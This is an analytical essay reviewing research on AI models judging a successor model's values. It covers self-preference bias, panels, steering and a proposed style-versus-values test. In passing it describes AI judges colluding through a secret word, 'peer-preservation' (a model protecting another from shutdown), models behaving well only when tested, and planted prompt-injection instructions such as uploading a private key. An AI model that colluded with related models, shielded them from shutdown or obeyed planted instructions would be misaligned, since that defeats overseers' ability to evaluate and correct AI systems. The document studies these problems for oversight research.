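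Here the model judged its own answers at every step, but this didn't keep its character stable, because the judge changed along with the answers. A predecessor that had finished training would at least stay fixed. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and nobody would put a model with only two billion parameters in charge of a successor. Many of the trained models also said "yes" to almost any question, so their claims about feelings shouldn't be read as values. The result is still a reason not to assume that models have the same character because they share an ancestor.

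### What a related judge might know better

There is still a good argument for using a related model as the judge. An unrelated model may have to infer another model's dispositions from its behaviour alone, whereas one built the same way might have more direct insight into them.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) collects the evidence for such privileged access. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data does. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind *Preference Leakage*) found that models explain their own internal workings better than other models do, even when those models are more capable. If some of this advantage extends to closely related models, a predecessor could notice things about its successor that an unrelated judge would miss.

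That is a big assumption, because both results are only about a model and itself. A successor may have a different size, different training data and a different history of corrections, and each difference makes the predecessor a worse guide to it. The advantage could also be smallest where it matters most, in noticing how the successor has changed.

Garg raises a more basic worry: if the best monitor shares a base model with its subject, it may also share the subject's dispositions, values and blind spots. Suppose both models tend to skip safety checks when a deadline is near. The predecessor might correctly predict that its successor will skip a check, yet see nothing wrong with it. The privileged-access results concern only the ability to predict behavior, which is separate from the ability to judge it.

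Still, a judge can look at what the successor does when doing the right thing is against its interests, instead of relying on style or an inside view. Suppose the judge again has a prior of 0.80, and the successor has made a mistake that nobody else has noticed. If a model with shared values would admit it 90% of the time and a model without them 30% of the time, an admission raises the probability of shared values to 0.92. An admission in this one well-chosen test therefore gives the judge about as much confidence as the mistaken judge drew from style. Concealment lowers the probability to 0.36.

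Repeating these tests is also useful because different dilemmas bring out different dispositions. The tests fail if the successor behaves well only when it believes it is being tested, another problem that Redwood Research mostly sets aside. If the judge reads about the successor's choice in the successor's own words, the familiar style could still influence its judgment.

### Judges with different characters

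Garg's own experiment comes closest to testing this worry. Garg had language models trained to have different characters evaluate the same stories.

The judge's character affected its scores for identical stories. So when a predecessor grades a successor, part of the grade reflects the predecessor's character, and a judge with a different character could grade the same successor differently.

This is different from favouring one's own kind. Judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, which is reassuring because we would expect a larger preference if a shared character or family made a judge trust an author much more.

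Judges from the author's model family were also no better at recognising its character. This is evidence against the idea that a related model has special insight into the author, at least when it has only a story to judge from. It fits the earlier findings that judges often can't identify their own text or their students' text, even when they prefer it. But this isn't quite the test needed to follow up the privileged-access results. A model predicting its own behaviour can draw on whatever produces that behaviour, whereas a judge reading a story has to infer the author's character from the text, and fiction may reveal little of it.

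Scoring a story is also easier and less consequential than deciding whether to trust its author. A judge could rate a related model's story only slightly higher than an unrelated model's and still trust the related model much more. The experiment makes it less likely that judges have a large general bias towards their own character, but it doesn't show how a judge would treat a successor when the successor's values are what it has to assess.

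### Judging values without seeing who wrote the answer

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had models grade one another's values directly. The models answered everyday questions from the forum AskReddit without knowing that they would be judged. A model acting as judge then received two answers, without their authors' names, and a "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as kindness. It commented on each answer separately, then chose the one that fitted the criteria better or declared a tie. If swapping the order of the answers reversed its choice, the result counted as a tie.

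The researchers fit a statistical model to these verdicts. Each model gets one list of numbers for its disposition, which describes how its answers come across, and another for its "judge lens", which describes what it pays attention to when judging. The better a judge's lens matches another model's disposition, the more often that judge prefers the other model's answers. From this the method calculates T_ij, the share of trust that judge i places in model j. The final scores t satisfy

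t_j = sum over all judges i of (t_i × T_ij).

A model's score is the trust it receives, with trust from high-scoring models counting for more. Chang and colleagues assume that a model that lives up to a value is also a better judge of it, though they say this depends on the value. A kind model is probably a good judge of kindness, but a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at judging plain speaking.

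The sum includes the judge's trust in itself, so a model's bias towards its own answers raises its score. If model A places 0.70 of its trust in itself and 0.30 in model B, while B places 0.40 in A and 0.60 in itself, A's score is 0.57. If A's trust in itself rises to 0.80 and B's verdicts stay the same, A's score rises to 0.67. That is a gain of 27 points on the Elo scale the researchers use for their rankings. Among eight models that otherwise trusted one another equally, the same increase in self-trust would add about 18 points. For comparison, the highest and lowest of eight models ranked on kindness were 116 points apart.

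Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent this, because a judge can still respond to a familiar style. Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version, which they call the greenbeard effect after an idea in evolutionary biology. They instructed some copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. As they added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas, the copies' scores rose quickly, while the ordinary personas' scores stayed roughly the same relative to one another.

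The secret-word models didn't always follow their instruction. The researchers expect that with a more forceful instruction, they would have dominated the ranking once they were in the majority. A line of related models that all favored one another's phrasing would have much the same effect, because their shared style would serve as the secret word, even without any instruction or intention.

### Voice and conduct in the value scores

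Several results suggest that judges in this setup respond to more than family resemblance. In a small run with two Claude models and two GPT models, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first both on criteria taken from Anthropic's principles and on criteria from OpenAI's specification for its models. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked last on both sets, though a strong family preference among the Claude judges should have helped both Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 also helped write the kindness criteria, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on them.

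Models' claims about their values were a poor guide to how other models judged their answers. On a kindness scale from 1 to 7, Grok 4 rated itself 7.00 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated itself 6.13, the lowest of the eight models. In the peer scores, Claude came third with 1530 and Grok sixth with 1484. A predecessor that asked its successor about its values would mainly learn how the successor talks about them, which is part of its style.

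The most relevant experiment gave each of five models five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had all 25 combinations judge one another. The persona explained 79% of the variation in kindness scores and the underlying model explained 21%. The same model could therefore rank much higher or lower for kindness depending on its persona, so the judges weren't simply rewarding a favourite model's style.

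But a persona changes a model's tone as well as its choices. A model told to be empathetic will use warmer words, and the judges may have rewarded the warmth. Under one of the kindness criteria, the judge is supposed to prefer real caring to a performance of it, which is hard when the judge sees only an answer to a stranger's question. The 79% could reflect values, tone or both.

Chang and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of seven people, including some of the researchers. The average distance between a person's scores and a model's was 0.3130, almost the same as the 0.3133 between two people's scores. That is encouraging for the use of models as judges of kindness. It is weaker evidence that style doesn't sway the models, since a pleasant tone also sways people. The people also disagreed a good deal, so matching them as closely as they match one another isn't a very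 demanding standard.

Chang and colleagues, like Garg, found that the judge's outlook mattered. When they had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures, the personas interpreted the same kindness criteria differently, on a spectrum from secular figures such as Feynman and Lenin to Pope Francis. A model and its successor might likewise accept the same written list of values but disagree about what it requires.

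### Grading what an agent did

Style should matter less when the judge reads a record of actions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey malicious instructions planted in the files, web content and program output they come across while working. For example, a script might contain a comment with an instruction to upload a private security key. A language model then read the record of each run and labelled it as compromised, not compromised or a refusal. A run counted as compromised only if the planted text influenced what the agent did, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted it.

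This is close to a test of values in the sense used here, because the user's task conflicts with an instruction the agent receives from someone else. Nguyen and colleagues also checked the outcomes with fixed rules, such as whether a protected file had changed. Across 19 models, 19.6% of attacks were successful according to the judge and 15.4% by the fixed rules.

Comparing the two figures is one way to look for family leniency. Suppose a judge reported 4 points more successful attacks than the rules did for other developers' models, but only 1 point more for its own family. The 3-point difference would suggest leniency but wouldn't prove it, because fixed rules miss some kinds of harm and different families may fail in different ways. Each task would also need its own check, because the family preference Pombal and colleagues found varied so much between tasks.

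A judge can also be lenient toward a model that doesn't resemble it. Researchers at Berkeley have described "peer-preservation", in which a model acts to protect another model from being shut down, and grading it leniently is one way to do that. Such a judge would be responding to what will happen to the other model, so rewriting the successor's text in a neutral style would not remove the leniency.

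### When the judge chooses again and again

A model might choose among many candidate successors, or select the text that each new version learns from. Slight preferences in these choices could add up to a large effect.

Chang and colleagues interpret their scores through a simple version of this, in which models take turns as judge and each judge passes the role to the model whose answer it rates best. In the long run, each model is the judge for a share of the time equal to its score. In the two-model example, A would be the judge 57% of the time, or 67% after its trust in itself rose by 0.10. The models in this thought experiment never change, whereas real successors learn from what their judges choose.

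In a 2026 experiment, a researcher first trained a measurable value into two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The value was either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency for the model to describe its own coding habits as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it ranked highest. The researcher then trained the model on those two answers and measured the value again.

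Two quantities from the first round predicted most of what followed. One is the spread of the value among the six answers, measured as a standard deviation. The other is the agreement between the judge's preferences and the value, measured as a correlation. Their product estimates how far the chosen answers differ from the average answer:

shift = spread × agreement.

If the answers average 0.40 on a scale of risk-taking, with a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.50, the chosen answers should average about 0.55, and the model moves roughly to that level in the next round. The researcher predicted the final value from first-round measurements alone with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

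The formula also implies that a judge selecting only for style can still change a successor's values if, among the answers it sees, the familiar-sounding ones are also the riskier ones. With a correlation of 0.30 and the same spread, its choices would raise risk-taking by about 0.09 in the first round. If style and risk are unrelated, the agreement is zero and the judge has no effect on risk-taking. It therefore offers no protection if some other part of training makes the successor more reckless, and will keep approving the successor as long as it sounds familiar.

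Agreement changed during these runs because it depends on the answers being judged, and training kept changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random starting point, the value went up in some and down in others. In another run, the value had climbed nearly to the top of the scale, but it fell after the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. This was a single trial, and all the runs were short, but the result suggests that a judge that actually responds to the value can correct a drift.

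The researcher didn't measure how familiar the answers sounded to the judge, so the role of style in these runs is unknown. The other experiments have a similar gap. Garg varied character and model family but had judges score stories, while the personas that Chang and colleagues used changed tone and conduct together. None of these studies varied style and values independently between a predecessor and its successor. The belief that a judge would mistake familiar style for shared values is therefore inferred from related results. None of the studies measured how often a successor with different values would sound the same, or how much that similarity would affect the predecessor's verdict.

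## Arranging the judgment so that resemblance earns nothing

Researchers have tried several remedies for self-preference, though none on a model judging its successor's values. The cause of the bias determines which remedies are likely to carry over to that case. An instruction to ignore authorship can help if the bias comes from the judge's guess about who wrote the text, but it should do little if the judge favors the wording itself.

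### Telling the judge to ignore authorship

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. In the hiring experiment, Xu and colleagues told the judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". They also tried a panel, in which two small models voted alongside the judge. The table gives each judge's preference for its own summaries over human ones, in percentage points, after the adjustment for text features.

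| Judge | No remedy | With the instruction | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the instruction's effect as evidence that it disrupts self-recognition. But the instruction has two parts, and the one about quality may have produced the effect by itself, perhaps by making the judges pay less attention to polish. Testing each part separately would settle this.

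The instruction also addresses only the difference between human and AI text. A successor and its rivals are all AI systems, so a developer would have to reword the instruction, and these results don't show that the reworded version would work between two models.

In another experiment, *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) warned Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference before it compared news summaries, but the warning changed none of its unearned votes for its own summaries. Lehr and colleagues found that telling a model to be neutral hardly reduced its favouritism. Such an instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but a developer shouldn't rely on it without measuring its effect on the judge they are using.

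### Adding more judges

The panel did better than the instruction for all three judges. Xu and colleagues chose Llama 3.2 1B and 3B as its other two members because they showed little self-preference, but both also seem to be poor judges, which probably explains the panel's better result. When the two models compared their own summaries with human ones, the measured text features explained almost none of their choices (a pseudo R² of 0.005 and 0.059, compared with 0.915 for GPT-4o).

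If the two small models voted at random, they would disagree half the time, and only then would GPT-4o's vote decide the result. The panel's preference would be half of GPT-4o's, or 41 points, even though no member had judged more fairly. The actual figure of 30 is lower, which could happen if both small models tend to pick the same position and so outvote GPT-4o more often.

Random votes dilute good judgment as well as bias. If GPT-4o alone picked the better summary 90% of the time, adding two random voters would lower that to 70%. The bias figures don't show whether this happened.

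Pombal and colleagues tested a stronger panel of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in their study. As the only judge of code, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20.15 times as often as unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so this is probably a ratio between two small error rates. Under the panel's majority vote, the ratio fell to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude's. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the panel's ratios were mostly lower than the individual judges', but no difference was statistically significant.

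GPT-5 can't have produced the remaining 4.18 alone. The panel passes failing code only if at least three members do, so at least two models from other developers must have made the same mistake. Errors in GPT-5's code may be harder to spot, or the judges may tend to miss the same kinds of errors. Either way, replacing GPT-5 with another judge wouldn't solve the whole problem.

### Why shared mistakes defeat a panel

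A majority vote removes mistakes only when the judges make different ones. If five judges each wrongly pass 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority will pass only about 6% of them, and adding judges reduces this further.

Now suppose 10% of bad answers contain a flaw that fools every judge, and the judges err independently on the rest. Each judge still passes 20% of bad answers overall, but the panel now passes about 11%. Adding more judges of this kind cannot bring that rate below 10%. Pombal and colleagues found overlapping mistakes among judges from five families, which suggests that real panels have this problem.

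A panel can even strengthen a preference its members share. If five judges each choose the familiar style 60% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. A panel of earlier models from the successor's own line could behave like this if each member slightly preferred that line's style.

Choosing panel members from different developers should help, but there is little direct evidence about how much. Pombal and colleagues analysed 2,497 possible panels and concluded that accurate members matter most, with diversity of model families contributing less. However, their regression predicts the average bias of the members judging individually, not the bias of the panel's vote, so it doesn't show which panels reduce bias. Its coefficient for accuracy is also positive, so the more accurate groups had more self-preference on average.

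Related models on a panel can also hide a bias from the people measuring it. Pombal and colleagues used a panel's verdicts as the gold label for medical conversations, where no program could check the answers. GPT-oss-120B was on that panel, and its measured self-preference ratio was 1.00, which indicates no self-preference. When they removed its vote, the ratio rose to about 1.3. A developer who checks a predecessor's verdicts against a panel should therefore leave the predecessor and its relatives off it.

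Disagreement within a panel can also help identify criteria to remove. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference after they removed criteria on which judges often disagreed. But agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is sound, because judges also agree when they are misled by the same flaw.

### Scoring one thing at a time

A judge that gives a single overall verdict may let one appealing feature influence how it rates everything else. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the judge choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen at least three times won.

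They tested this on four of their most biased judges (LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models), and the bias score fell by 31.5% on average. Having the judge explain its reasoning before a single verdict did not reliably help.

Much of that average comes from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. Bias in the other three models must therefore have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still recognise clearly better answers, which makes this a safer remedy than a panel with random voters.

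Counting five verdicts can't remove a bias that affects all of them. If a judge rates its own phrasing as clearer, it may also rate the argument as more logical and the treatment as deeper, and the vote will favour its own answer as strongly as before. The remedy works only where a narrow question makes the judge assess something other than style. A question about accuracy might do that, but one about clarity probably won't.

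Judges can be biased even when they answer very narrow questions. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference and family preference on code when judges marked a rubric, a list of criteria that are each either met or not, even though a program could check every criterion. In the instruction experiment, judges showed slightly more self-preference when they marked one criterion at a time than when they marked the whole list together.

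The subtler mistakes of strong models probably don't explain all of the self-preference on code. Pombal and colleagues grouped code by how often all twelve judges had marked it correctly. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5 still passed its own failing code 7 to 15 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

Where the criteria are less objective, family preference can change a model's overall score. On medical conversations, Gemma 3 4B overrated its larger relatives, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, by 8.5 and 5.8 points out of 100, relative to its usual leniency or strictness. It overrated itself by 10.9. Criteria about communication were more susceptible to self-preference than criteria about accuracy. This suggests that self-preference could also distort the grading of values, where a criterion such as "shows real concern for the user" depends heavily on tone.

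### A second judge from another family

If a judge favours models from its own family, a model from another family could check its verdicts. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on other biases. One model answered a question and wrote out its reasoning, and a second model read both before giving the final answer. The questions had known answers, but each prompt contained something that might mislead the first model: a claim that most people chose a certain option, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion.

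| Arrangement | Majority opinion | Expert endorsement | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, checked by Qwen2.5 72B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, checked by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |

The cross-family check gave more correct answers than the same-family check for three of the four biases. But the two checks began with different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. A fairer test would have GPT-4o and another large Qwen model check the same answers. For the irrelevant-remarks bias, Qwen2.5 72B did best with no check, though the differences there are small enough to be noise.

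Other outside models often reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried five of them as checkers for Qwen2.5 72B, and in 13 of the 20 combinations of checker and bias, accuracy fell below Qwen's accuracy alone. The most striking case was Kimi K2.5, which was 87.5% correct under the majority-opinion cue when it answered by itself, but when it checked Qwen's answers, only 40.0% of the final answers were correct. A model's own resistance to a bias is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will correct another model.

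The results also don't show that the most different model makes the best checker. Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the models responded to a shared set of prompts. By this measure, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o were about as similar as models from one family, while Kimi was the least similar to the others. Yet GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the biases, and Kimi was the worst for two.

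It is uncertain whether any of this applies to self-preference, because a second model can notice a misleading remark in the prompt and set it aside, but a familiar style runs through the whole text and is harder to notice. If the second model also reads the first one's reasoning, it may adopt a biased account of why the familiar answer is better. It would be safer for an outside judge to read only the answers and reach its own verdict before anyone compares the two verdicts.

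### Changing what happens inside the judge

The remedies above leave the judge unchanged. Barzdukas and colleagues, including Roytburg, instead altered Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity while it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used gold labels from three unrelated models to sort the judge's votes into unearned votes for itself, earned votes for itself, and correct votes for GPT-3.5.

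They looked for a direction in the judge's internal activity, as Ackerman and Panickssery had done for self-recognition. They subtracted the average activity for biased verdicts from the average for fair ones. Adding this direction should make the judge behave more as it did in the fair cases. They also used a second method to search for a direction that made the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary when its vote for its own summary was unearned. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on examples of all three kinds of vote.

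The table shows how many votes each method reversed. A good remedy should reverse as many as possible in the first column and as few as possible in the other two. The two directions come from the versions in which the judge did not know who wrote each summary.

| Method | Unearned votes for itself | Earned votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged direction | 97% | 87% | 23% |
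| Searched direction | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The second column shows that the averaged direction reversed nearly all the votes the judge had cast for itself, whether deserved or not. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the judge became fair, since a judge that always voted against itself would also have no unearned self-preference.

The cost depends on how common each kind of vote is. Suppose a judge casts 60 earned votes for itself, 40 unearned ones and 50 correct votes for its rival, so that 110 of its 150 votes are right. The averaged direction would leave it with about 85 correct votes and the searched direction with about 96. Fine-tuning would give it 119, so the method that removed the fewest unearned votes would be the only one to improve the judge. (Barzdukas and colleagues say they fine-tuned on all the examples, so the judge may already have seen the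 cases they tested it on.)

They suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or something more complicated than a direction. A simpler possibility, on the second view, is that the judge sincerely believes its summary is better in both the earned and the unearned cases. The two may then look much alike internally, and any push that reverses one kind of vote will tend to reverse the other. The experiment covers only one small judge and one rival, so it can't settle the matter, but it shows why anyone who reports a drop in self-preference should also report what happened to the votes that were right.

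### A test that crosses style with values

A developer can test whether any of these remedies works on a predecessor by varying style and values separately. The test uses dilemmas in which aims conflict. For example, an assistant finds a mistake in its finished work an hour before a deadline, and nobody else has noticed it. In one answer the assistant reports the mistake, as the predecessor would, and in the other it says nothing and delivers the work on time. Each answer appears in both the predecessor's style and an unfamiliar one, making four versions per dilemma. The predecessor scores each version separately, from 0 to 10, on how much it would trust the model that wrote it.

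Here are some invented average scores.

| Style of the answer | Same values as the judge | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Comparing answers that express the same values isolates the effect of style. A familiar style adds 1.6 points when the values match the judge's and 1.8 when they don't, an average of 1.7. Comparing answers in the same style isolates the effect of values. Shared values add 1.2 points in the familiar style and 1.4 in the unfamiliar one, an average of 1.3.

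In the familiar style, this judge's score drops from 8.6 to 7.4 when the values change, so a test that used only that style would make the judge look reliable. But the judge scores the familiar-style answer with changed values higher (7.4) than the unfamiliar-style answer with unchanged values (7.0). With a pass mark of 7.2, it would approve the wrong successor and reject the right one.

If resemblance had no effect on the scores, both rows would be the same, for example 7.8 for shared values and 6.5 for changed ones. A developer can repeat the test with each remedy and see whether the 1.7-point gap between the rows shrinks while the 1.3-point gap between shared and changed values remains. A remedy that halved both gaps would leave the two answers in the wrong order, because the gap due to resemblance would still be larger.

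The result depends on the rewriting, because the judge may be right to give the unfamiliar version a lower score if that version has lost a reason or a caveat. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that both versions give the same decision for the same reasons, and rate how well each is written. Both versions should also go through a rewriter, so that both carry its traces. The judge's perplexity on the answers can confirm that one style is more familiar to it than the other.

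People, or models unrelated to the predecessor, should also label the values in each answer, by deciding what the answer would have the assistant do and which value that action puts first. If the predecessor decides which answers share its values, style could influence its labels in the same way as its scores.

A judge from a second family should then score the same answers. Suppose it also prefers the predecessor's style, but by only 0.5 points. Those 0.5 points may reflect better writing or a preference that language models share, and the human ratings can help distinguish the two. The other 1.2 points are specific to the predecessor. The test also needs enough dilemmas to estimate the style effect precisely. If the effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.6 with ten dilemmas and 0.2 with a hundred.

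To find out whether recognition or familiarity causes the style effect, the experimenter could truthfully tell the judge that an unrelated model produced the final wording, then repeat the test.

The numbers apply only to the styles and values the experimenter chose. An answer that conceals a fraud would probably lower the score by much more than 1.3 points, and a slight change of wording would raise it by much less than 1.7, so the test can't show that style generally matters more than values. Some values are also hard to separate from style, since a considerate answer rewritten in a curt tone may no longer be considerate.

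Passing the test would show only that the judge can infer values from written answers to these dilemmas. The successor may act differently in situations the test doesn't cover.
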